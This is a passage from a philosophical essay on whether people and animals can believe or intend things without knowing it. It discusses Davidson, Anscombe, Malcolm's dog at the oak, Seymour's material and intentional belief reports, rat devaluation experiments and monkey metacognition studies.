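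Davidson concluded that we can also intend to do something without believing that we will do it. H. P. Grice had argued the opposite. In Grice's example, a man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that the police want to question him and he may be in prison by then. Grice thought the man should have said that he intended to go *if* he was not in prison. Davidson replied that the man's first statement was misleading but accurate. If the man had to mention everything that might stop him, he would end up saying that he intends to go if nothing prevents him, which would give us almost no information.

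One answer on Anscombe's behalf is that the man with the carbon paper intends only to *try* to make ten copies, and that he knows he is trying. Davidson finds this unnatural. We would normally say that he is trying to make ten copies and that he intends to make them.

A better answer relies on the difference between doing something and having done it. Someone can be walking to the station, and know it, even if an accident later prevents her from arriving. Similarly, the man might know that he is making ten copies without knowing whether he will end up with ten. This distinction also helps with an objection that Kneer considers even more powerful than Davidson's: while we are still acting, there is no fact yet about whether we will succeed, and so nothing to know. But it doesn't fully resolve the carbon-paper case, because the man doubts, even as he writes, whether he is marking the bottom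 sheet at all.

Whether he knows that he is making ten copies may depend on how we fill in the story. If he can lift the sheets and go over any faint words, he plausibly knows. If he gets one attempt and has no idea how hard to press, he may not know, but then ten legible copies would be luck, and it's less clear that he made them intentionally. (Someone who buys a lottery ticket in order to win does not win intentionally.) Davidson needs a case in between, where success is due to the agent's skill but the agent can't count on it. An archer who hits a distant target one time in three seems to be such a case. When she hits it, she does so intentionally, but she doesn't know as she shoots that she is hitting it.

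So the claim probably has exceptions. But Anscombe herself wrote that people are rarely wrong about what they are doing under its "more immediate descriptions", which allows for some mistakes. The man knows that he is writing and pressing hard, but is unsure what is happening further down the stack. Newstead defends a version of Anscombe's theory on which people *normally* know what they are intentionally doing. That seems compatible with an archer or copyist occasionally not knowing.

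The man with the carbon paper is very unlike Oedipus. If we ask him why he is making ten copies, he won't be surprised by the description. He might say that ten people need one and that he hopes the carbon paper is working. He has first-person authority over his intention and lacks only information about the paper. Davidson's example suggests that we can do something intentionally without knowing that we are succeeding, but it doesn't show that we can intend something without knowing that we intend it.

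### What Oedipus has to answer for

It matters which descriptions we choose, partly because we blame people for what they do. Davidson holds that a person is the agent of whatever he does intentionally under at least one description. If I tip out a cup that I think contains tea, and it contains coffee, then spilling the coffee is something I do, though not intentionally. If the coffee spills because you jog my arm, spilling it isn't my action. My action remains mine however anyone describes it, so an officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, has still sunk the *Bismarck*.

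By this standard Oedipus killed his father and married his mother, and he can't deny it, only say that he didn't mean to. Davidson says we typically accuse people by saying what they did, and excuse or justify them by saying what they intended. Sophocles has Oedipus respond in both ways. In *Oedipus the King* he blinds himself when he learns what he has done, and in *Oedipus at Colonus*, as an old man, he protests that he acted in ignorance.

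But we don't excuse people for everything they didn't intend. The man at the pump did not intend to poison anybody, on Anscombe's definition, but he knew that he was doing it, and "I was only doing my job" is a terrible excuse. We also blame people for not knowing things they should have found out. If Ann takes her neighbour's umbrella by mistake, she isn't a thief, but she is careless if his name was on the handle. Oedipus had been warned that he would kill his father and marry his mother, so he might have thought twice before killing an older man or marrying an older woman.

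The repressing Oedipus is harder to judge. In a sense he believed that Jocasta was his mother, and the belief influenced his choice. But he couldn't treat it as a reason to call off the wedding, because he didn't know he had it. The man at the pump, by contrast, could have stopped when he thought about the poison. That seems a good reason to blame the repressing Oedipus less than the man at the pump, even if his marriage was less of an accident than the ignorant Oedipus's.

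## A dog barking at the foot of a tree

In his 1972 lecture "Thoughtless Brutes", Norman Malcolm describes a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see it swerve, so it rears up against the trunk of the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm points out that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

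Unlike Oedipus, who rejected one description of his bride and accepted another, the dog doesn't accept or reject descriptions, so if it has a belief, it can't avow it in any wording. Seymour requires that the subject of an intentional report would accept the report if they understood its words. We could ask whether the dog would, but a dog that understood "the cat went up the oak" would be so unlike Malcolm's dog that we couldn't learn anything about his from its answer.

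Malcolm was replying to Descartes, who denied that animals think because they never declare their thoughts in speech. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Descartes seems to have meant thoughts that come to mind at a particular moment. Malcolm doesn't credit dogs with such thoughts. We say that the dog *thinks* the cat went up the oak, but we would not say that it "has the thought that" the cat went up the oak, because, as *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human* explains, having a thought implies framing a proposition. The dog can think the cat went up the oak without framing one. People often think things in the same way. Ann grabs her keys and runs because she thinks the bus is about to leave, and she may never put that to herself in words.

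Seymour's view that his dog, Fido, has material beliefs and no intentional ones resembles Malcolm's, but the two philosophers classify human beliefs differently. Malcolm would say that while Ann is thinking about her umbrella, she still thinks Paris is in France but doesn't have the thought, and in that respect she resembles the dog. For Seymour, her belief about Paris is intentional, and the dog has nothing like it. Ann can also have the thought that she left the oven on without believing that she did. So Malcolm distinguishes a mental event from a standing attitude, while Seymour distinguishes reports that assume authority from reports that don't.

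Malcolm relies heavily on what we would naturally say, but people also naturally say that a car doesn't want to start, so we still need to know what would make the report about the dog true. Malcolm's dog seems to pass the repaired version of Seymour's test, which covers the causes of the dog's state as well as its behavior. The dog saw the cat run toward the oak, and it would presumably have gone to the maple if it had seen the cat swerve. Waiting at the foot of the right tree is also a reasonable way to try to catch a cat, even if barking isn't.

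### The oldest tree in sight

Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), retells Malcolm's story and asks how the dog thinks of the tree. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Davidson had already argued along these lines in "Thought and Talk" (1975). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever has a belief about a tree thinks of the tree in some particular way, so one report of the belief can be true and another false even though both mention the same tree.
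2. If a creature doesn't speak, nothing it does gives us good enough evidence to choose between such reports.
3. The dog doesn't speak.
4. So we have no good reason to say that it believes the cat went up the oak, rather than the oldest tree in sight.

Couto (2022) gives a similar case, in which Fido wags his tail because his owner is home. His owner happens to be the President of the United States, but we would hesitate to say that Fido believes the President is in the White House.

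The second step is too strong as it stands. We could take the dog to a garden with an older tree and see whether it still chases cats to the oak. Dogs presumably don't keep track of the age of trees, so this test would quickly rule out "the oldest tree in sight". Several philosophers, including Armstrong, have argued that we could narrow down the remaining candidates by studying what an animal can tell apart. We could also stipulate that the word "tree", in a report about a dog, attributes no more to the dog than its behaviour requires. But some candidates would probably remain after any test. It is hard to imagine what a dog would do differently if it thought of the oak as a tall thing that cats climb rather than as a tree.

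Armstrong also replied more directly, in a 1973 book, that our ordinary reports of what animals believe are transparent. When we say that Fido believes the cat went up the oak, we pick out the situation his belief is about without saying how he thinks of it. So we may replace "the oak" with any other description of the same tree, including "the tree the cat did not go up". On this reading, the dog believes that the cat went up the tree it did not go up. That sounds absurd, but we can say the same sort of thing about Ann, who goes to an empty fridge because she thinks it has a drink in it.

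Armstrong assumes that the dog has concepts of its own that apply to the same things as our words "cat" and "tree", but it may not. Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, asks what we should say if the dog had chased a squirrel up the tree instead. Perhaps the dog would have been in the same state, because it thinks of both cats and squirrels as things to chase. Armstrong could retreat to the simpler report that the dog believes, of this cat and this oak, that the one went up the other. The dog would then need some way of keeping track of each, but neither way would have to match one of our words.

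Davidson argues against even this report. He holds that nobody can have a belief about a tree without many other true beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, have leaves and don't fly. He gives no fixed list, but he thinks that if a creature has too few of these beliefs, we have no grounds for saying its belief is about a tree rather than something else. And we can't find out whether a dog has such beliefs, because it can't tell us.

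The Internet Encyclopedia objects that no two people share all their background beliefs, so on Davidson's view no two people could have beliefs about the same thing. This isn't quite fair, since he requires the beliefs to be true, not identical. But he does require many of them, and a toddler who points at an oak and says "tree" may know nothing about roots or sap, yet we have no doubt what she is talking about.

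In a 1979 paper, Stich presented the difficulty as a dilemma. Our everyday psychology fits Fido very well. When his master puts a meaty bone in his dish, Fido sees it and comes to believe that it is there. He may infer other things from this belief, he loses it if he sees someone take the bone away, and it leads him to act when combined with his desires. So he seems to have beliefs. But a belief has to be a belief that something is the case, and Stich thinks we can say what someone believes only if they share enough of our other beliefs. Fido has no idea that bones come from skeletons, so it seems wrong to say that he believes there is a *bone* in his dish, and no other word does better. If we can't say what he believes, he may seem not to believe anything. Stich ended up agreeing with his young son, who said of animals and their beliefs, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

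Hutto tries to escape the dilemma by denying that every belief has a content. On his view, the dog's attitude is directed at a situation without representing it as being one way or another, so we don't have to find the right words for what it believes. But Malcolm's dog has made a mistake. An attitude that doesn't represent the cat as being anywhere can't be false, so Hutto would have to say that the dog is merely unsuccessful. That doesn't capture the mistake, because a dog that chases the cat up the right tree and never catches it is also unsuccessful, but not mistaken.

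It seems better to accept that our reports are approximate. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, borrow an example from Eric Schwitzgebel in which Davy comes home crying after his first day at school. His mother tells his father that Davy thinks Ms Sanchez is too strict. Davy may not know his teacher's name, but the report still explains why he is crying. We also use people's beliefs to explain what they did two thousand years ago, though they lacked many of ours. Starzak and Newen conclude that a report can be useful and justified if the subject's belief is similar enough to what our words convey, and that how similar it has to be depends on what we are trying to explain. "The dog thinks the cat is in the oak" is close enough to explain the barking.

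### A coin that isn't there

Davidson himself thought that the question about the oak only weakens our confidence in reports about animals. His main argument is different, and Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, sets it out like this:

1. If a creature has any propositional attitudes, it has beliefs.
2. If it has beliefs, it has the concept of belief.
3. If it has the concept of belief, it has a language.
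4. So if it has any propositional attitudes, it has a language.

If this is right, Malcolm's dog doesn't even want to catch the cat. The first step is plausible, since it is hard to see how a dog could want to catch a cat without believing anything about where the cat was.

Davidson supports the second step by considering surprise. Suppose Ann believes that there is a coin in her pocket, reaches in and finds nothing. According to Davidson, to be surprised she has to realise that what she believed was false, which requires her to think of it as a belief. Merely going from one belief to its opposite isn't enough. He also thinks that anyone who believes something must be capable of surprise when it turns out to be false. So every believer needs the concept of belief.

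The third step depends on how a creature acquires this concept. To have it, a creature must understand that things can be different from how it takes them to be. Davidson thinks it can learn this only through what he calls *triangulation*, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses. If Ann calls a tree an oak and Jay calls it a maple, they can discover that at least one of them is wrong about something they both see. To do so, each must attribute a belief to the other, and Davidson thinks they need language for that.

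Davidson doesn't require believers to know about each of their beliefs. On his argument, Kate could have had her belief about her mother before she knew of it, since she had the concept of belief and could be surprised by a missing coin. The argument therefore rules out Fido's beliefs but not unconscious ones. Dogs' lack of first-person authority alone wouldn't show that they have no beliefs.

Peter Carruthers has a good reply to the second step, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To be surprised, Ann needs only a mechanism that detects a conflict between "there is a coin in my pocket" and "there is no coin in my pocket". When it detects one, it makes her alert, widens her eyes and turns her attention to the pocket. For Carruthers, her surprise consists in her awareness of these changes. The mechanism compares what she believes with what she now sees, and she need not think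 about having believed anything. The same could happen in the dog. Suppose the cat yowls from the maple, and the dog stops barking, pricks up its ears and runs over. The dog has changed its belief about where the cat is without having any thoughts about its beliefs.

Roskies thinks Davidson's argument fails however we understand "the concept of belief". Having the concept might mean understanding that other people can believe something false. Most developmental psychologists think children don't understand this until they are about four, but children of two or three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be very strange to deny that they have beliefs. The second step would then be false. Some later experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they do, the third step is false instead.

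Perhaps Davidson only means that a believer must be able to notice when things are not as it took them to be. Roskies replies that infants can do this without language. Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if only one toy was there than if both were. Davidson could say that staring at a toy isn't surprise in his sense, since the infant may not be thinking that it had been wrong about anything. That seems fair about the infants, but he would then have to explain why a believer needs the more demanding kind of surprise, and the coin example doesn't show that.

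The third step also has a gap. Robert Lurz points out that Davidson relies on his earlier arguments to show that one creature can't attribute beliefs to another without language. At most, those arguments show that we aren't *justified* in attributing beliefs to animals that don't speak, but people often do so anyway. If we can attribute beliefs without justification, perhaps animals can too, and then they could triangulate.

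Hans-Johann Glock, in *Animal Minds: A Non-Representationalist Approach*, distinguishes philosophers who see a categorical difference between human and animal minds from those who see only differences of degree. In an earlier paper, "Animals, Thoughts and Concepts" (2000), he took a position in between. He found Davidson's argument from the concept of belief unconvincing, but thought that the arguments about fine distinctions and background beliefs show something about how much thought depends on language. On his view, animals can have simple thoughts, those they could express in their behaviour. The dog can think that the cat is in the oak, because it can show this by waiting there. It can't think that the cat will be back next Wednesday, because no nonverbal behaviour could distinguish this from thinking that the cat will be back on Thursday.

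Davidson would probably not be satisfied, because a snail also responds differently to different things, and he thinks that responding is not enough for believing. Couto quotes Davidson's remark that toilet training a dog is like fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow, because in neither case does anything come to understand that it had been doing something wrong. He has a point about training, but there is a lot of room between a bathtub and somebody who understands what an error is, and we need some way to tell where a dog falls.

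### Dogs, plovers and hungry cats

Starzak and Newen offer one. They start from the fact that a belief doesn't dictate any particular action. If Harry believes that the sun is shining, he may go to the beach because he wants a tan, or stay at home because he is worried about skin cancer. By contrast, some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest whenever they smell oleic acid, a chemical that corpses give off. We can predict what such an ant will do just from knowing that it has smelled the acid, so we gain nothing by adding that it believes its nestmate is dead.

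The piping plover is a less obvious case. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, this small bird drags a wing as if it were broken, lures the predator away and then flies off. This looks like clever deception, and the plover can even learn which people are harmless. But Starzak and Newen say that once it has classed something as a predator in this situation, it always puts on the same display. It learns when to perform, but it can't use what it has learned for anything else.

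They therefore count a state as a belief to the extent that it carries information without being tied to one response, and that the animal can combine it with other information and with different wants. The animal must also be able to revise the state in response to new evidence. A state can therefore be more or less like a belief. These conditions also mean that we can have reason to think an animal has beliefs before we can say exactly what it believes, contrary to what Stich's dilemma led us to expect.

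Malcolm's story is too short for us to tell how his dog would do. Barking at a tree after a chase could be as fixed a routine as the plover's display. If the dog really believes the cat is in the oak, that belief should also help explain what the dog does when it wants something else. If it were afraid of the cat, it should keep away from the oak, and if it had lost interest in chasing, it might walk past without barking.

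Curry (2023), in *Morgan’s Quaker gun and the species of belief*, thinks that ordinary reports need much less support than this. When his cats meow round their bowls at 7:28 one evening, he says that they believe it is dinner time, though he feeds them at nine. He means that they tend to act, react, think and feel as if it were dinner time, and isn't proposing a theory about the inner causes of the meowing. He calls such a pattern an *attitude of belief*. A *cognitive state of belief*, by contrast, is an inner part of the mind that some scientists posit to explain how behaviour comes about. Curry thinks that cats plainly have attitudes of belief, and that we don't yet know whether they have cognitive states of belief. He says that people who accuse him of treating his cats as little humans have confused the two.

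This is a different distinction from Seymour's. A person can have authority over a belief in Curry's first sense and still have inner states of the second kind that she knows nothing about. Curry is right that a pet owner isn't doing brain science. But he also mentions a well-known animation of moving triangles, which people readily describe as if they had minds. The triangles fit our idea of a believer for as long as the film lasts, so a report of an attitude of belief can't be true just because some behaviour strikes us as a believer's. Curry could answer that the triangles have no tendencies beyond what is on the screen, whereas we can move the cats' bowls or feed them early and see what they do. That is reasonable, but it makes his reports, too, depend on what the cats would do in other circumstances.

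### Does Seymour answer Davidson?

Seymour says that material reports of a dog's beliefs can be true, and that a creature without language has no intentional beliefs. Davidson could accept the second claim and could hardly reject the first, because he never denied that it is useful to describe dogs in this way. We might even find it useful to describe a heat-seeking missile as if it wanted to hit a plane. Roger Fellows argues in *Animal Belief* (1998) that even if the best explanation of why Fido rushed up to a bone-shaped piece of plastic is that he believed it was a bone, this gives us no reason to think that he literally believed it. If a material report is only a useful description of this kind, Seymour has conceded Davidson's point and differs from him only in terminology.

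Parts of Seymour's account support this suspicion. He declines to say whether there is any fact of the matter about what people believe, let alone what dogs believe. Under his 1992 formula, the missile would also have a belief, because by turning towards the heat it will reach the plane only if the plane is there. And the raincoat example in *Two Concepts of Belief* doesn't help with Fido, because he has never stated a belief that someone could reword.

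Readers of Davidson also disagree about how much he denies. Couto argues that he is a sceptic who holds only that we could never confirm that an animal without language thinks. This reading fits Davidson's argument about the oak, but it is harder to reconcile with his main argument, which concludes that such an animal has no beliefs. Starzak and Newen take him to mean just that. If Couto is right, Davidson denies only that anyone could show that Seymour's reports are literally true, and leaves open whether they are.

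But one can argue that Davidson's objections concern what a material report leaves out. In his first argument, he assumes that a report of a belief must capture how the subject thinks of things, which a material report isn't meant to do. In his main argument, he assumes that a believer must be able to recognise its mistakes as mistakes. A dog can make a mistake, and correct it when the cat yowls, without recognising it as one. We also use material reports to explain much of what Ann does. When she runs for the bus, we say that she thinks it is about to leave, without assuming that she has considered whether she thinks so. If this is literally true of Ann, we need a reason to treat the same sort of report as a figure of speech when it is about the dog.

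Davidson's reason would be that Ann acts for reasons she can recognise and weigh, while the dog may only be behaving as if it had reasons. The difference is real, but it seems to concern what Ann can do with her beliefs, and he hasn't shown that having a belief requires that ability.

On balance, Seymour's distinction answers Davidson, but only if a material report requires more than Seymour's formula does. The subject has to be in a state that carries information about the cat, changes with the evidence and guides different actions when the subject wants different things. If the dog barks at the oak after every chase, wherever the cat went, then "he thinks it's up there" is just a lively way to describe a habit. But if the dog goes to whichever tree it last saw the cat climb, and keeps away from that tree when it is frightened of the cat, we have good reason to mean the report literally.

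## Experiments on rats and monkeys

A rat in a laboratory presses a lever and eats the food pellet that drops into a tray. Anyone watching would say that it presses because it wants the food and believes that pressing brings it. Edward Thorndike's law of effect is an old alternative that mentions neither beliefs nor wants. According to this law, each pellet strengthens a connection between the rat's situation and the movement it has just made, until the sight of the lever is enough to set off the pressing. Both explanations fit what we see, so to choose between them we have to change something that would affect the rat's behavior under only one of them.

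In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set two conditions for explaining an action by a belief and a desire. The animal must act because it believes that the action causes a certain outcome (the *belief criterion*) and because it currently wants that outcome (the *desire criterion*). *Actions and Habits* (2018), a chapter on the theory behind these criteria, adds that the belief and desire must produce the action through practical inference, the kind of reasoning that leads Ann to the fridge when she wants a drink. Heyes and Dickinson call such an action "intentional", meaning only that it comes from states that are about something. They don't ask whether the animal knows that it has these states, so a report that meets their criteria can still be a material one.

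The criteria also help to repair Seymour's 1992 test, under which a rat that presses a lever for food would count as believing every truth of arithmetic. An experimenter can change what the rat has learned about the lever, or how much it likes the food, and see whether it still presses. No comparable experiment could show that the rat presses because it believes that 7 is prime.

### Putting a rat off its food

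Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, carried out the best-known test of the desire criterion nine years before it had that name. It had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind of food that did not depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods by making them ill after they ate it. For the experimental group, this was the food they had earned by pressing. For the control group, it was the free food.
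3. All the rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

The rats that had come to dislike the food they used to earn pressed the lever less than the control rats did. Adams and Dickinson ran the experiment twice, once with the two foods on separate days and once with the foods alternating within each session, and got the same result both times.

No food came in the last stage, so the rats could not have learned from experience that pressing now brought food they disliked. If food had merely strengthened a connection between the lever and the movement, that connection should have been as strong as before, because the illness had followed eating, not pressing. The result makes sense if the rats combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is horrible.

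The control rats had also been ill and gone off a food, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. Adams and Dickinson later checked that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. The comparison also shows that the report "The rat is pressing for food" is too vague, since it matters which food the rat has gone off. But we may call that food "sucrose" or "the pellets in the blue tin", because a material report doesn't imply that the rat thinks of it in either way.

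One could still object that the lever just reminds the rat of the food and that this reminder makes it more active, so researchers test the belief criterion separately. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual method, contingency degradation, in which an animal that has learned to press for food starts to receive the same food whether it presses or not. It then presses less, although it still likes the food and the lever is still there. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, which treats the two criteria as the classic definition of goal-directed action, trained each rat on two actions and degraded their contingencies selectively, to check whether the rat cuts back on the action that has become pointless or does less of everything.

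It is less clear what the rat wants. In some later experiments, rats drank sucrose, became ill, and then pressed as much as ever for more of it. They pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again between the illness and the test. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) explains that a rat has to discover by tasting the sucrose that it is now unpleasant. Similarly, if Ann was sick after eating oysters, she may happily order them again and feel her stomach turn only when they arrive.

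Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats pressed less even without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected this was because his rats had fewer steps between pressing the lever and getting the food. To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. In the session where this earned them sucrose, the rats performed each action about six times a minute on average. Eight rats received an injection that made them ill right after the session, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats injected right after the session performed the second action less than the others but the first action about as often. In a further experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action as well.

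Judging by the first action, these rats still wanted sucrose the day after it had made them ill, but judging by the second, they did not. Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions, and that only the process behind the first relies on what the rat has learned by tasting. "It has gone off sucrose" is therefore a good report for explaining why the rat is slow to perform the second action, but it would lead us to expect the wrong thing about the first.

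### Habits

A well-practiced rat may keep pressing a lever for pellets even after experimenters have given it an aversion to them and it would refuse them if offered. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews such experiments. Psychologists call this pressing a habit, meaning that the situation triggers the movement and the rat's view of the outcome has no influence on it. Thorndike's description seems to be right about such a rat, and "it is pressing because it wants a pellet" is false, although the rat looks just like a beginner that does want one.

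The amount of practice doesn't settle which description is right. Bouton reports that rats can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses when they can press throughout a long session. But when rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone, their pressing still depended on whether they liked the food, even after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. The predictability of the food mattered in these experiments. Rats that could earn food during every tone formed a habit, while rats that could earn it during only half the tones did not, even with the same number of rewarded presses. Bouton thinks rats, like people, stop attending to what they are doing once they know how it will turn out. Dickinson's earlier explanation was that highly practised animals no longer experience any correlation between how much they press and how much food they get.

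Other results are harder to fit into either account. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were insensitive to a change in the food's value after two or eight training sessions, but sensitive to it after sixteen. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* found that rats pressing for alcohol were still sensitive to its value after at least 100 sessions. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that in experiments on people, a goal-directed action can look like a habit if the experimenters haven't made the outcome unattractive enough.

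Habits are also easier to undo than one might expect. Bouton and his colleagues found that when they moved a rat that pressed a lever out of habit to a different box, its pressing again depended on whether it liked the food. The same thing happened when they unexpectedly gave rats another food for half an hour just before the test. The rats apparently still knew what the lever did but had stopped using that knowledge, and either change made them use it again.

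This limits what we can conclude when an animal fails the test. If a rat keeps pressing for pellets it dislikes, we shouldn't explain its pressing by a belief that pressing brings pellets, but it may still have that belief. Bouton describes doing something similar. He was driving to his laboratory one day when he realised that it was Sunday and that he had meant to go to the grocery store. He had wanted to go to the store the whole time, but was driving to the laboratory out of habit.

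### Allen and Bekoff's objections

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff thought Heyes and Dickinson's tests were too strict. Heyes and Dickinson set out Allen and Bekoff's objections and reply to them in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995).

One objection is that nobody can test a claim about an animal's beliefs in isolation. If the rat doesn't do what we expected, we can always keep the claim and give up some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agree and give an example. When rats that learned to press for sucrose solution while hungry are made thirsty instead, their pressing changes only if they have previously tried both the sucrose and the ordinary food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might see no change and wrongly conclude that no desire was involved. The objection is therefore a good reason to be cautious about negative results, but it doesn't show that the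 positive result with the aversive food is unreliable.

Allen and Bekoff also complained that the tests pay too little attention to how animals evolved and how they live. Bekoff and Allen (1997) explain in *Cognitive Ethology* that researchers who study animal minds from an evolutionary point of view prefer to test animals in near-natural conditions. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the tests would be least informative there. Evolution has made most animals' behaviour suit their natural surroundings, so it will look sensible there whether or not a belief guides it. We have to test the animal in unfamiliar surroundings to find out whether one does.

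That is a good reply, but in strange surroundings an animal may fail to get what it wants even if it has beliefs about how to get it. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a food bowl moved away from chicks when they approached it and towards them when they backed off. The chicks kept running at the bowl. This doesn't show that they had no beliefs about how to get food. A person who uses a tiller for the first time also keeps turning the boat the wrong way, even though she has plenty of beliefs about steering. Allen and Bekoff pointed out that the chicks still got the food about 30% of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching it worked.

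Heyes and Dickinson answer with data from a pigeon. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which it pecked. At first the pigeon kept pecking, so food no longer followed the signal and the pecking died away. Once it stopped pecking, food followed the signal again and the pecking came back. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had been pecking because it believed that pecking brought food, then getting food without pecking should have weakened the belief. Instead, that food started the pecking again. This is a convincing reason not to say that the pigeon was pecking in order to get food, though it still seems to have expected food when it saw the signal.

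Finally, Allen and Bekoff suggested that a state could be about something even if the animal doesn't use it to work out what to do. Their examples were a predator's "search image" of its prey and a bee's "cognitive map". Heyes and Dickinson ask how we could tell that such a state was about anything for the bee, and not just for us, unless it produced behaviour that made sense given what it was about. That seems a fair demand, but an animal can meet it without having beliefs about the effects of its own actions. Malcolm's dog can show us where it thinks the cat is by which trees it goes to and which it avoids, whether or not it believes that barking will make the cat come down.

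### Does the rat have to know what it wants?

Savanah's *Can Rats Reason?* mentions a view on which rationality indicates self-consciousness. If that were right, a rat that passed both of Heyes and Dickinson's tests might have some knowledge of its own mind. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* argues that animals can have reasons for acting in particular contexts without full conceptual abilities. The experiments fit Hurley's view better, because to press less, the rat must connect the lever with a certain food and find that food disgusting, but it need not think of itself as finding the food disgusting.

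Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, proposes looking for a more demanding ability, which is to distinguish how things appear from how they are. He describes male vervet monkeys that were rougher with an infant when they couldn't see its mother. Sometimes she could see them from behind a one-way mirror, and she was more aggressive towards them afterwards. After this had happened a few times, males that found a one-way mirror in their cage paid more attention to it than to the infant. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, and it may only show that the males had learned to associate mirrors with trouble. But looking for this ability is the right next step, because an animal that distrusted its own perceptions would be on the way to reflexive self-knowledge.

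### Monkeys that decline a test

Most experiments on whether animals know anything about their own minds give the animals a way to avoid a difficult question. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, describes a typical one. An animal sees a screen with many or few lit dots and has to press one key for "dense" and another for "sparse". A correct answer earns food and a wrong one brings a delay. A third key lets the animal skip the trial. Many animals learn to use this key mostly on the difficult screens. People do the same, and say that they weren't sure.

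But the animal may know only about the screens, having learned that medium ones tend to bring delays and that the third key avoids them. Or it may be responding to its own hesitation. When a screen is ambiguous, the animal looks back and forth without pressing anything, and it could learn to press the third key whenever it notices itself doing this. As Comstock says, it would then be reading its body and not its mind. People can do this too, for example when someone realises from her shaking hands that she is nervous.

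Robert Hampton designed a better test, published in 2001 as "Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember". Each of two monkeys saw a picture on a screen, and then the screen went blank for a while. After that, the monkey could usually either take a memory test, in which it had to pick out the picture from several others, or decline. A correct answer earned a favourite food and a wrong answer earned nothing, while declining always earned a less attractive food. On some trials, the monkey had to take the test.

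Both monkeys did better on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. If they had declined tests at random, they should have done equally well on both. They also declined more often on the occasional trials when Hampton hadn't shown them a picture at the start. Since a monkey had to choose before it saw the pictures in the test, it couldn't have been avoiding difficult-looking pictures or noticing that it was slow to pick one. The most natural explanation is that its choice depended on whether it remembered.

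Peter Carruthers accepts this much but denies that the monkeys must represent their own memories. He explains their choices using only beliefs and desires about the world, which vary in strength. Suppose a monkey saw a picture of a flower. If it remembers the flower well, it strongly expects to get its favourite food by taking the test, so it takes the test. If the memory has faded, the expectation is weak, and the less attractive food seems the better option. The monkey doesn't need a belief about how strong its belief is, because a stronger belief simply has more influence on what it does. For cases like the dense and sparse screens, Carruthers adds a "gatekeeping" mechanism. When the animal is about equally inclined to press either key, this mechanism delays the action and makes the animal look again or try something else. People experience this as feeling uncertain, but the mechanism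 itself only compares inclinations.

Comstock thinks simple learning explains the early experiments with screens but not the later ones. In one later design, the animals received feedback only after a whole block of trials, so they couldn't link each reward or delay to a particular response. They still skipped the difficult trials. This looks like strong evidence against simple learning, but Mike Le Pelley argued in 2012 that a simple model of learning from rewards could produce the same pattern.

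The strongest evidence from monkeys is probably a 2015 study by Benjamin Basile, Hampton and others, in which rhesus monkeys could either take a memory test at once or see the answer again first. They tended to choose to see the answer when their memory was poor. The experimenters tested rival explanations, such as that the monkeys were responding to their own behaviour or following a fixed routine, and found no support for them. They concluded that a monkey can use the strength of its memory as a cue. This makes it hard to deny that monkeys *monitor* their memories, in the sense of responding differently depending on how good those memories are. It doesn't refute Carruthers, because a state can act as a cue without the animal representing it as a memory.

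We can therefore say literally that a monkey remembers a picture, and that it can tell when it remembers well enough to take the test. We can't yet say that it knows that it believes the picture was a flower. Such reflexive self-knowledge would require the monkey to represent the belief *as* a belief, while success in the experiments requires only that the strength of the memory affect its choice. After her therapy, Kate knows that she distrusts her mother, but only because her therapist told her. The monkey can tell that its memory is poor without being told, but as far as we know it has no thoughts about its memory.

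First-person authority would require even more. When Ann says "I think it was a flower", she tells us what she believes, and we normally take her word for it. A monkey that declines the test does something like saying "I don't remember", but when it takes the test, it only touches a picture. If we then report that the monkey believes it saw a flower, it has made no claim about its own belief that could support or contradict our report.

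## Unconscious beliefs and wants

Ruth tells her analyst that she adores her brother. But she is late only when meeting him, she forgets his birthday and nobody else's, and she keeps dreaming that he has lost his job. The analyst suggests that she resents him because their parents paid for his education but not hers. Ruth thinks this over and agrees that nothing else explains the pattern. Yet when she asks herself whether her brother has wronged her, she still thinks he hasn't, because he was a child at the time and never asked for the money.

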